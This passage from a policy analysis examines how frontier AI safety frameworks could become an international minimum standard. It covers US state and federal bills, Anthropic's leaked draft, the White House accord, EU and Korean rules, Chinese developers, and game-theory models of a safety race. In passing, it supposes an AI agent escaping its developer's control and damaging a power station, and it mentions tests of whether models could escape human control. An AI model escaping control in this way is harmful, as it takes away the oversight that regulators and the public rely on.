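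The overlap in people and dates supports this account but does not show who borrowed which clause from whom. CSIS also had a reason to stress the account, since it was urging an American administration hostile to European regulation to build on the state laws. If the account is right, it slightly weakens the case for an international floor. Agreement among a few dozen people and a handful of companies in several places is less reassuring than separate governments reaching the same answer, and it is weak evidence of what India or China would accept.

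The analysis stops in June 2026. It therefore predates the most serious federal bill, Anthropic's own draft and the White House accord of September.

### A new pledge or copied statutes

A renewed summit pledge would be the quickest route, because companies can make one without waiting for a parliament. Nobody had secured one by December 2026. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027, and a useful pledge there could be short. Each signatory would publish a framework by a fixed date, and the host government would publish a list of those that did. The pledge would still cover only companies that chose to sign.

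Most of the law so far has come from copying statutes, but only within the United States. New York and Illinois built on California's act, and Massachusetts is considering a similar one. A copy can also leave out the core requirement to publish a safety framework. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes Connecticut's version as narrower, focusing on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblowers.

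Utah's attempt failed. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only cause, but it shows that the spread of these rules from state to state can stop when the federal government objects. Fiefia, who won a state senate seat in November, plans to bring the bill back.

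Outside the United States and Europe, South Korea has come closest. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to systems above a compute threshold that the government sets by decree, currently 10^26 operations. Their operators must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. An operator could hardly do this without writing something like a framework, but the article does not explicitly require one or require publication. The maximum fine under the act is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

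South Korea has therefore adopted something close to the European approach, in which companies report to the regulator but not to the public. The article may also apply to few models for now, because Naver, the Korean company with a published framework, probably trains its models with less compute than the threshold.

China checks many public AI services before launch, mostly for their content, but does not seem to require a published plan for catastrophic risk. Other governments may borrow different parts of the Californian approach. Singer and colleagues expect many of them to want confidence that a model has passed safety tests before release, or a report when it causes serious harm within their borders. A government could get both without asking for a framework.

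### One filing for several regulators

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts a document that a company has filed with another. Larkfield would send its framework to the AI Office, and New York would treat its own requirement as met.

Mutual recognition works elsewhere when both sides judge the same thing. American and European drug regulators have relied on each other's factory inspections since 2017, after spending years checking that their inspectors worked to equivalent standards. Safety frameworks have no shared standard yet. The AI Office can judge whether a developer's measures are adequate, while California judges only whether the developer followed its own framework. If Europe treated compliance with California's law as sufficient, it would give up its check on adequacy.

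A more basic obstacle is that California doesn't require developers to file the full document with anyone, so the state has nothing to pass on. The AI Office has the full document but must keep it confidential, and could share it only with a foreign authority that had agreed to do the same. No such agreement seems to exist for frameworks.

Incident reports would be an easier start. Suppose an agent built by Larkfield escapes the company's control, permanently disables a power station and injures a worker, and nobody is in further danger. According to CSIS, the EU Code would give Larkfield two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, New York 72 hours and California 15 days. One form, due by the earliest deadline, could serve all three. California's SB 53 already lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting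 rule, and extending that clause to foreign rules would be a small amendment.

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a looser, voluntary scheme. Since 2025 it has published companies' answers to a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The questions cover AI in general, but the scheme shows that one filing can serve readers in many countries.

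### A treaty

A treaty would be the strongest route but also the slowest. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, the UK and the EU have signed it. It requires governments to adopt measures for managing AI risks, but it gives them wide discretion over how to treat private companies and does not require developers to publish anything. No government seems to have proposed a treaty text on frontier safety frameworks.

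American participation would be hard to secure. Ratifying a treaty takes the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that November's elections gave Democrats 56 of the 100 seats, so at least eleven Republicans would have to join them if everyone voted. The president would also have to want the treaty, and the administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Congress could instead approve an agreement by ordinary majorities, or pass a national law and leave other countries to match it.

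### What a federal law would change

Whichever route other countries take to an international standard, American states cannot join on behalf of the United States, because the Constitution forbids them to make treaties. A federal law would give the US government something to offer in negotiations, and would cover the country where most frontier developers are based. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* similarly argues that the United States is well placed to shape global governance because its government has classified intelligence, expertise in weapons defence and the ability to coordinate with allies. The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act included a title on international cooperation and American leadership on standards (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

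Representatives Obernolte and Trahan later split that draft into separate bills. The one on catastrophic risk is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out a duty to write, follow and publish a framework that is stronger than California's in several ways:

- **Content.** A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. California has no equivalent, so a vague threshold that is probably lawful there could fail the federal test.
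- **Coverage.** The duty would start at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. That would catch many companies that live on investors' money, which SB 53 misses.
- **Fines.** The maximum is $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield's fifteen-person test counted as a violation for sixty days, the maximum fine would be $60 million, the same as the European limit for a company of its size.

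A weakness of the coverage rule is that the official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. A cheap but dangerous model below 10^26 operations would therefore not be covered until Congress acted, whereas the AI Office can designate such a model itself.

Because the law's definition of a developer includes any entity in interstate or foreign commerce, it could also extend the duty, without a treaty, to foreign companies that sell models in the United States.

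The bill could also cap the duty. As introduced, Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, so the bar seems to cover existing laws despite the word "new". If Congress passed that version and an international floor later required more, no state could adopt the stricter rule first to show that it works, as Illinois is doing with audits.

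Earlier attempts at preemption went further and did not succeed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an executive order that December set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. He said "three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

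The industry's main argument is that one national rule costs less to follow than fifty. At the same debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that conflicting state definitions burden small firms most. His group estimates that preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the three state framework laws are nearly identical and the companies they cover are among the largest in the world.

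On 19 November Trahan's office released an outline that would turn Section 9 into a floor. State laws more protective than the federal one would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text is not public. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version has a real chance of passing the House, which Democrats will control from January.

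A court would have to decide how to judge which law is "more protective". Suppose the federal law requires a yearly audit and New York's does not, but New York's requires frameworks "in detail" and the federal law does not. If a court compared the laws as wholes, New York's might be preempted, including its requirement for detail. That requirement would survive a clause-by-clause comparison. An international minimum standard would raise the same question, so it should specify that laws be compared clause by clause.

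### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been showing its own bill to a small number of congressional offices when Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill's main provisions would require developers to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the Commerce Department about major incidents. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly.

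Critics said little about the published plan and concentrated on three other parts, one of which was the power to stop a model. Under the draft, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode observed that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving it alone. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue an order directly, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one, with court review afterwards.

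Critics also objected to the rules for evaluators, who would register with Commerce but certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. The third complaint was that the draft would override the state laws while giving Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

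Some critics approved of parts of Anthropic's text. Hashim praised the provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. Bullock, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called it "pretty reasonable" and thought its auditors would have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act. He also offered a reason for the weak powers to stop a model, which is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. The worry has some basis, since in June the federal government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. But a court can guard against abuse without a rule requiring it to count only one side's harm.

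*Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian-language news article, reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, complained that a lower threshold for frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. That seems unlikely if the bill keeps the test in Anthropic's earlier policy proposal, which according to Baker Botts covers only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

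Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied on 18 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) reprints his full statement, in which he defended the principle that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, as it did for nuclear power. He also wrote that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and rules on a lab's ability to shut down a model. The principle is sound, but the leaked draft did not meet it.

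In this dispute, Anthropic, its critics and the sponsors of the main House bill all want developers to publish a safety plan, so that duty is the easiest to pass. It is also the easiest to offer in exchange for something else. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was offering Congress some transparency, with little enforcement, in exchange for overriding the state laws, in the last weeks of a Republican Congress. An international text faces a similar danger if governments offer a published framework in place of audits or powers to stop a model.

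| Proposal | Published framework | Outside check | Who can stop a dangerous model | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, to federal minimum requirements | Yearly audit, plus licensed evaluators for the largest developers | Commerce secretary, by temporary order | Overridden in July's version; stricter ones survive in November's outline |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Yes | Registered evaluators without a licence | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Partly overridden; Anthropic is revising this |
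| White House accord | No | An external auditor or evaluator | No one, beyond the company itself | Unaffected |

### The White House accord

President Trump prefers voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives, who lead or represent Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, although both companies have published frameworks (*Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

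Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the controls work, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge. The accord includes an outside check, which California's law leaves optional, but not the public document that the law requires. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly and develop standards.

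The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord innovative and liked the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence, a feature Bullock criticized in Anthropic's draft. Cato worries that rules imposed in advance tend to be too prescriptive and to harm innovation, and it thinks that doing without licences reduces that risk. Bullock worries that a company that picks and pays its own auditor will look for a lenient one. His concern seems stronger here, because only a handful of companies would be hiring and each would matter a great deal to an auditor's income. A regulator could address it by licensing auditors or by assigning them from an open list.

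Cato also found gaps in the accord. It does not bind new developers that have not signed, smaller companies had no say in it, and it does not define "robust" controls or limit what the government may do to a company that falls short. The first gap is the most serious for an international minimum standard, because all six signatories are American and the accord offers no way for a foreign company or government to join.

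Cato says the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, might enforce the accord by punishing a signatory that breaks a public promise. Specific promises would be easier to enforce. The commission would struggle to prove that Larkfield's controls were not "robust", but it could readily prove that Larkfield promised sixty graduates and used fifteen. However, the accord does not require Larkfield to publish the document that would contain that promise.

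## Whether a duty to publish would stop a race to the bottom

The last premise in the case for an international minimum standard is that a shared duty to publish stops countries, and the developers they host, from undercutting one another. Nobody seems to have measured whether it does, and the oldest of the state laws is less than a year old. A simple model can at least show how much a careless company would have to lose from exposure before it changed its behaviour.

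### Two developers choose their safeguards

Suppose Larkfield has one rival, an invented company called Marlowe. Each chooses between strict safeguards, which cost money and delay releases, and lax ones. The table shows Larkfield's score in each case, which reflects its profit, its reputation and its share of the damage if something goes wrong. Marlowe's scores follow the same pattern.

| | Marlowe is strict | Marlowe is lax |
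|---|---|---|
| Larkfield is strict | 3 | 1 |
| Larkfield is lax | 4 | 2 |

If Marlowe is strict, Larkfield gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If Marlowe is lax, Larkfield gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Larkfield therefore does better with lax safeguards whatever Marlowe does. Marlowe reasons the same way, so both are lax and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

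A duty to publish does not forbid lax safeguards, so it can change a company's choice only if readers notice the laxity and the company loses something as a result, such as a contract or some of its best engineers. If that loss is r, lax safeguards now score 4 − r against a strict rival and 2 − r against a lax one. Strict safeguards score 3 and 1, so they are the better choice in both cases exactly when r > 1.

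A strict company gets 3 against a strict rival and 1 against a lax one. If r is 1.5, a lax company gets 2.5 and 0.5, so both companies choose to be strict and get 3 each. If r is 0.8, a lax company gets 3.2 and 1.2, so both stay lax and get 1.2 each. The duty has then lowered their payoffs without making anyone safer.

The model assumes, doubtfully, that exposure harms a company equally whatever its rival does. When Marlowe is strict, a journalist can ask why Larkfield is not. When both are lax, Larkfield can call its safeguards normal for the industry. Suppose r is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Two strict companies will then stay strict, since each gets 3 by doing so and 2.5 by becoming lax. Two lax companies will stay lax, since each gets 1.5 by doing so and 1 by becoming strict. On these numbers the duty could preserve good practice but not create it, which is a reason to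 adopt it before standards slip.

### What could make exposure expensive

Fines are the obvious way to push r above 1. Suppose one point in the table is worth $50 million a year to Larkfield, which has $2 billion in revenue. California can fine it at most $1 million per violation, so the attorney general would have to prove more than fifty violations a year. The largest European fine for a company of that size, $60 million, would be enough only if Larkfield thought it had a better than five-in-six chance of paying it. Under the state laws, a company that writes down lax safeguards and follows them pays no fine for them, so its losses depend on how readers of its framework react.

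Customers are unlikely to react strongly, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Employees may matter more. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg Opinion column, mentions reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are worried that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. A company that lost a team of senior researchers over safety could easily lose more than it had saved. But these employees already know about the models from the inside, without a published framework.

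Public grading gives some idea of what exposure achieves on its own. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index put xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud well behind the three leading companies, but noted promising recent steps at some of them. It also found that the latest round of risk assessment at one of the three leaders had left out a human uplift trial, a test like Larkfield's exercise with sixty graduates. Exposure may have pushed some of the weaker companies to improve, but one of the stronger ones dropped an expensive test despite its good reputation.

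Publication could also work without a penalty if rivals watch one another. Suppose both companies release a model every year, and each stays strict until it learns that the other has been lax, after which it is lax for good. A company that is lax first gains one point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses one in every later year (2 instead of 3). It has no net gain from being lax if it values each year at least half as much as the one before. If its rival takes two years to discover the lapse, the threshold rises to about 71 per cent. Anything that reveals lapses sooner therefore helps even fairly impatient companies to stay strict.

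One drawback of this arrangement is that rivals punish a lapse with a race to the bottom, which harms the public as well as the company that lapsed. The clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards when a rival does works in much the same way. Another drawback is that rivals need to know what a company did, but its framework contains only what it promised to do. Zhang and colleagues cite the researcher Jonas Schuett's point that the high cost of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply superficially.

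### Governments that court developers

Two governments that both want to host Larkfield face a similar choice. Each can require strict safeguards or offer a lighter regime, and each fears losing the company to the other. Everyone can already see which countries have a law, so publishing Larkfield's framework does not expose a lax government. Some other loss would have to deter a government from choosing the lighter regime.

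In the United States, the federal government has threatened to penalize strict states. According to CSIS, America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that federal agencies consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding AI-related funds, and limit the money if its rules are onerous. If that threat lowers a strict state's scores by half a point, from 3 and 1 to 2.5 and 0.5, the advantage of being lax grows from 1 to 1.5.

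Laws that apply wherever a product is sold give developers less reason to move to countries with weaker rules. If Larkfield moved to a country without a framework duty but kept selling in Europe, the AI Act would still apply to it, so it would gain little by moving. This depends on the size of the market. A developer would not give up sales in the EU to avoid writing a framework, but it might well give up sales in a country of five million people.

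A framework is also cheap to write, and few companies would move their headquarters to avoid publishing a forty-page document. Governments are more likely to compete by weakening expensive rules, and legislators have dropped several of those. California and New York, for example, both removed a requirement for outside evaluation from their final texts, New York after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. So a shared duty to publish would probably survive competition between governments, mainly because dropping it would attract few companies.

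### When good compliance is a bad sign

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) examines the same problem in treaties. It responds to scholars who found that countries mostly keep their agreements with little threat of punishment, and who concluded that enforcement matters little. The paper compares their reasoning to that of a school board member who counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where budget cuts have reduced rehearsals, and in a rival district that made no cuts. She finds about the same number in both and decides that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

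Countries also choose which treaties to write. Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation could support a cut of no more than about 37 per cent.

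Downs and colleagues found the same pattern in real agreements. Countries made most of their cuts in emissions of CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, so their good compliance is weak evidence that the treaty caused the cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its members cheated. One Japanese cruiser was 20 per cent larger than announced. Some arms treaties signed around 1990 look like exceptions, because they made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that the cuts were as deep as they seem, since the Soviet system whose behaviour the treaties changed was about to disappear.

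The argument implies a trade-off between how much a duty requires and how many countries join. Because each country decides whether to join, a demanding duty with real penalties will attract fewer members, and a duty that every country accepts probably requires little.

The Seoul commitments fit this well. Publishing a document was the shallow part, since three of the signatories had already done so. The promise to stop was deep, and four of the six companies that had written it out in full have since weakened it, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Eight of the twenty companies failed to do even the shallow part, which also fits, because a shallow agreement still needs a small penalty and Seoul had none. Anthropic's decision to keep its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 counts against this reading, because it was consistent with the pledge, as CSIS points out,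 and must have cost the company sales. But Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, and nobody can say how much the pledge contributed.

Supporters of a shallow duty can reply that governments often deepen such duties later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs. Amendments in 1990 required a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 the members brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. World trade rules grew from a modest agreement on tariffs in 1947 into the World Trade Organization (WTO). In AI, the audit requirement in Illinois came a little over two years after the voluntary promise at Seoul.

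The reply is sound, but the precedents had features that a bare duty to publish lacks. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and its members can tighten existing cuts by a vote that binds all of them. Downs and colleagues note that the WTO made retaliation almost automatic, whereas its predecessor had authorized it only once. A minimum standard that governments hope to strengthen therefore needs a review date and a way to amend the text without negotiating a new agreement. Preempting state law would make strengthening it harder, because states have so far been the first to try stronger duties.

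### Four developers

A minimum standard also has to cover the developers that might undercut the others. Four hypothetical companies illustrate how far the present rules extend. Alder trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations and sells it in the EU. Birch used 3 × 10^26 operations and has $200 million in yearly revenue. Cedar used the same amount as Birch but has $5 billion in yearly revenue. Dogwood operates in a country that doesn't require developers to publish a framework, and it releases its models' weights for anyone to download.

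| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU | Must it publish a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Not covered, since it is below 10^26 | Covered by the AI Act; owes a framework if it signs the Code | No; at most a summary |
| Birch | Lighter duties only | Covered if it sells there | No; at most a summary |
| Cedar | Fully covered as each law takes effect | Covered if it sells there | Yes |
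| Dogwood | Lighter duties if its model is above 10^26; full duties only if it also passes the revenue test | Covered on paper if its model is above 10^25 and available there | Rarely, and enforcement would be difficult |

Cedar is the only company that clearly has to publish a framework. It is also the company most likely to have written one anyway, so the duty probably changes little about what Cedar does.

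Birch falls into the most worrying gap in the American laws. Its model is as powerful as Cedar's, and it probably wants to increase its revenue quickly. Even its lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, are weakly enforced in California. SB 53's fines, as METR summarizes them, apply to large developers, so Birch could fail to report an incident without being fined. The revenue test was meant to spare small companies, but a company that can afford 3 × 10^26 operations is not small in any relevant sense. The FRONTIER Act would cover Birch if it had also spent $1 billion on AI development over three years.

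Dogwood's location does not exempt it. The AI Act applies to models that a foreign company makes available in the EU, even for free, and its open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so if Dogwood belonged to a large online retailer, the parent's sales would put it over the $500 million threshold, leaving only the compute test to meet. An independent lab that gives its models away would probably never reach that threshold.

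Collecting a fine from Dogwood would be harder than imposing one. A company with no staff or assets abroad can ignore a foreign regulator, and no authority can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. An American business that only hosts the model did not develop it, so it has no duty to publish a framework for it.

Suppose that, in the first game, being exposed as lax lowers Cedar's payoff by 1.5 and doesn't affect Dogwood's. Dogwood will be lax whatever Cedar does. The duty makes Cedar strict, because Cedar then gets 1 instead of 0.5. But Dogwood gets 4, whereas without the duty each would have got 2. Cedar therefore has a strong motive to lobby against the law, to write an escape clause into its framework or to promise less in the first place.

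### Chinese developers and their frameworks

Dogwood resembles many real companies. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone.

METR lists no framework from the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul, but Chinese developers have made other promises at home. In an industry pledge of December 2024, seventeen companies promised to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. According to Zhang and colleagues, a new version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. These pledges cover testing and repair but include no plan for what a company will do when a test goes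 badly. Zhang and colleagues also cite a survey by Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations.

In July 2025, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI as a model for developers. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, and crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release. Chinese commercial developers have plenty of examples to copy, at home and abroad.

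According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by the day of launch. Many of the 857 were probably too weak to be dangerous, and the firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, so the 3.6% figure exaggerates the problem. More seriously, the firm found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

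That may already have changed. Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November. According to The Standard's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), the company removed material on writing exploits and breaking into systems from the training data. Tencent (2026) promised a system card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. Thorbecke reports that the card ran to 81 pages and included independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. She adds that DeepSeek paid an outside party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control, that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of its latest model, and that Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed.

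No law required these steps, so they count against the idea that companies outside the duty will always be lax. But a system card reports on a model and does not replace a framework. Readers can learn how Hy4 scored in November, but not what score would lead Tencent to hold back its next model.

Beijing has so far preferred to check developers itself. It relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing (The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026), and has begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of AI agents. A state-affiliated institute, CAICT, invites companies to register their models for evaluation, then issues certificates and publishes the results (ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*). Despite its name, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is state guidance from TC260, a national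 standards committee, rather than a developer's own safety framework. Its preface warns that AI may come to improve itself at a speed and in a direction that humans can't foresee or control. Thorbecke credits this edition with adding the risk of losing control, but Zhang and colleagues had already found it in the 2025 edition. According to SemiAnalysis, the guidance imposes no duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

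These documents suggest that a Chinese developer could face a large r for reasons unrelated to readers. Thorbecke argues that the Communist Party has little incentive to tolerate machines that might threaten its grip on power. A company whose agent ran out of control might lose far more in Beijing than in Sacramento. But Cedar cannot see this pressure, and a company that cannot tell whether its rival is strict will tend to assume it is not.

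A minimum standard without China would still give the public documents from American and European companies to check, and the AI Act covers Chinese models above its threshold when companies offer them in Europe. But such a standard would do much less to stop a race, because the companies it covers could always cite competition from those it doesn't. Chinese officials and media already resent rules that others write. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily as saying that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global".

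The most promising route to a Chinese framework requirement is a proposal by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, that Chinese regulators require both catastrophic risk evaluations and frameworks. China already divides its response to emergencies into four phases, and a framework would fit the first two, prevention and early warning. Officials also recently announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI, which could include such a requirement. A Chinese law would probably have developers send their frameworks to a ministry, as South Korea does with risk assessments, and the public would see only what the ministry released. The talks between Trump and Xi at November's APEC summit produced only general language about keeping AI under human control, so a domestic law looks more likely than a joint agreement.

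### What supporters and critics would add

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. It said the act lacks verification, minimum standards, a way to update the rules and a power to respond to emergencies.

Verification has the largest effect in the game. Suppose Larkfield loses 4 points if a lapse comes out. If journalists and whistleblowers uncover one lapse in ten, r is 0.4. If a yearly audit uncovers six in ten, r is 2.4, well above the threshold. Without an audit, California would have to raise the loss from each exposed lapse sixfold to get the same effect. The advocacy group quotes the California expert report's example of the tobacco industry, which distorted public understanding even though the evidence was available. But an audit like the one in Illinois checks only whether a company keeps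 its promises, so a company that followed a weak framework would pass.

Minimum standards close that gap by making a weak promise itself a violation. The advocacy group cited New York's RAISE Act as the better model because the version the legislature passed required reasonable safeguards and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. New York's final text contains neither rule. The closest American proposal is now the FRONTIER Act, which would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The EU Code already asks for adequate measures.

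The power to update the rules matters more for an international text than for a state law. California's legislature can amend SB 53 in any session, but Congress may take years to agree on a change, and dozens of governments would probably take longer. If the text fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations and developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a third of that, the standard would no longer cover those models. Giving a technical body the authority to adjust the thresholds would solve this, though some governments will dislike giving up that authority.

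An emergency power covers cases in which every incentive has failed. The advocacy group points out that when a company finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 requires it to reduce the risk only if it has promised to do so in its own framework. CSIS expects that the case for legally compelling developers to withhold dangerous models will grow stronger, because the public now depends on each company's goodwill. It also warns that approval before release is not enough, because regulators need to keep monitoring a model afterwards.

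For a company like Dogwood, however, nearly everything depends on what happens before release, because once the weights are public, a regulator cannot switch the model off and anyone can strip out its refusals. Government testing before release would help, and it could build on the agreements America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before they reach the public. Those agreements are voluntary, and all five companies are American. Restricting open models also has a drawback. Hugging Face used an open model from Z.ai to analyse July's intrusion because the more tightly restricted American models were less useful for the work.

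Each of these additions makes the duty more demanding and so harder for some governments to accept. Trade negotiators faced the same problem in 1979, when some countries wanted stricter rules on subsidies and technical standards than others would sign. They wrote separate codes that bound only the countries that joined them, and in 1995 the WTO made most of the codes compulsory for all its members. A minimum standard for frontier AI could start the same way. Every member would require developers to publish a framework, and a smaller group would also require yearly audits and buy AI for government use only from developers that passed them. The purchasing rule would give foreign developers a reason to accept an audit before their own governments required one.
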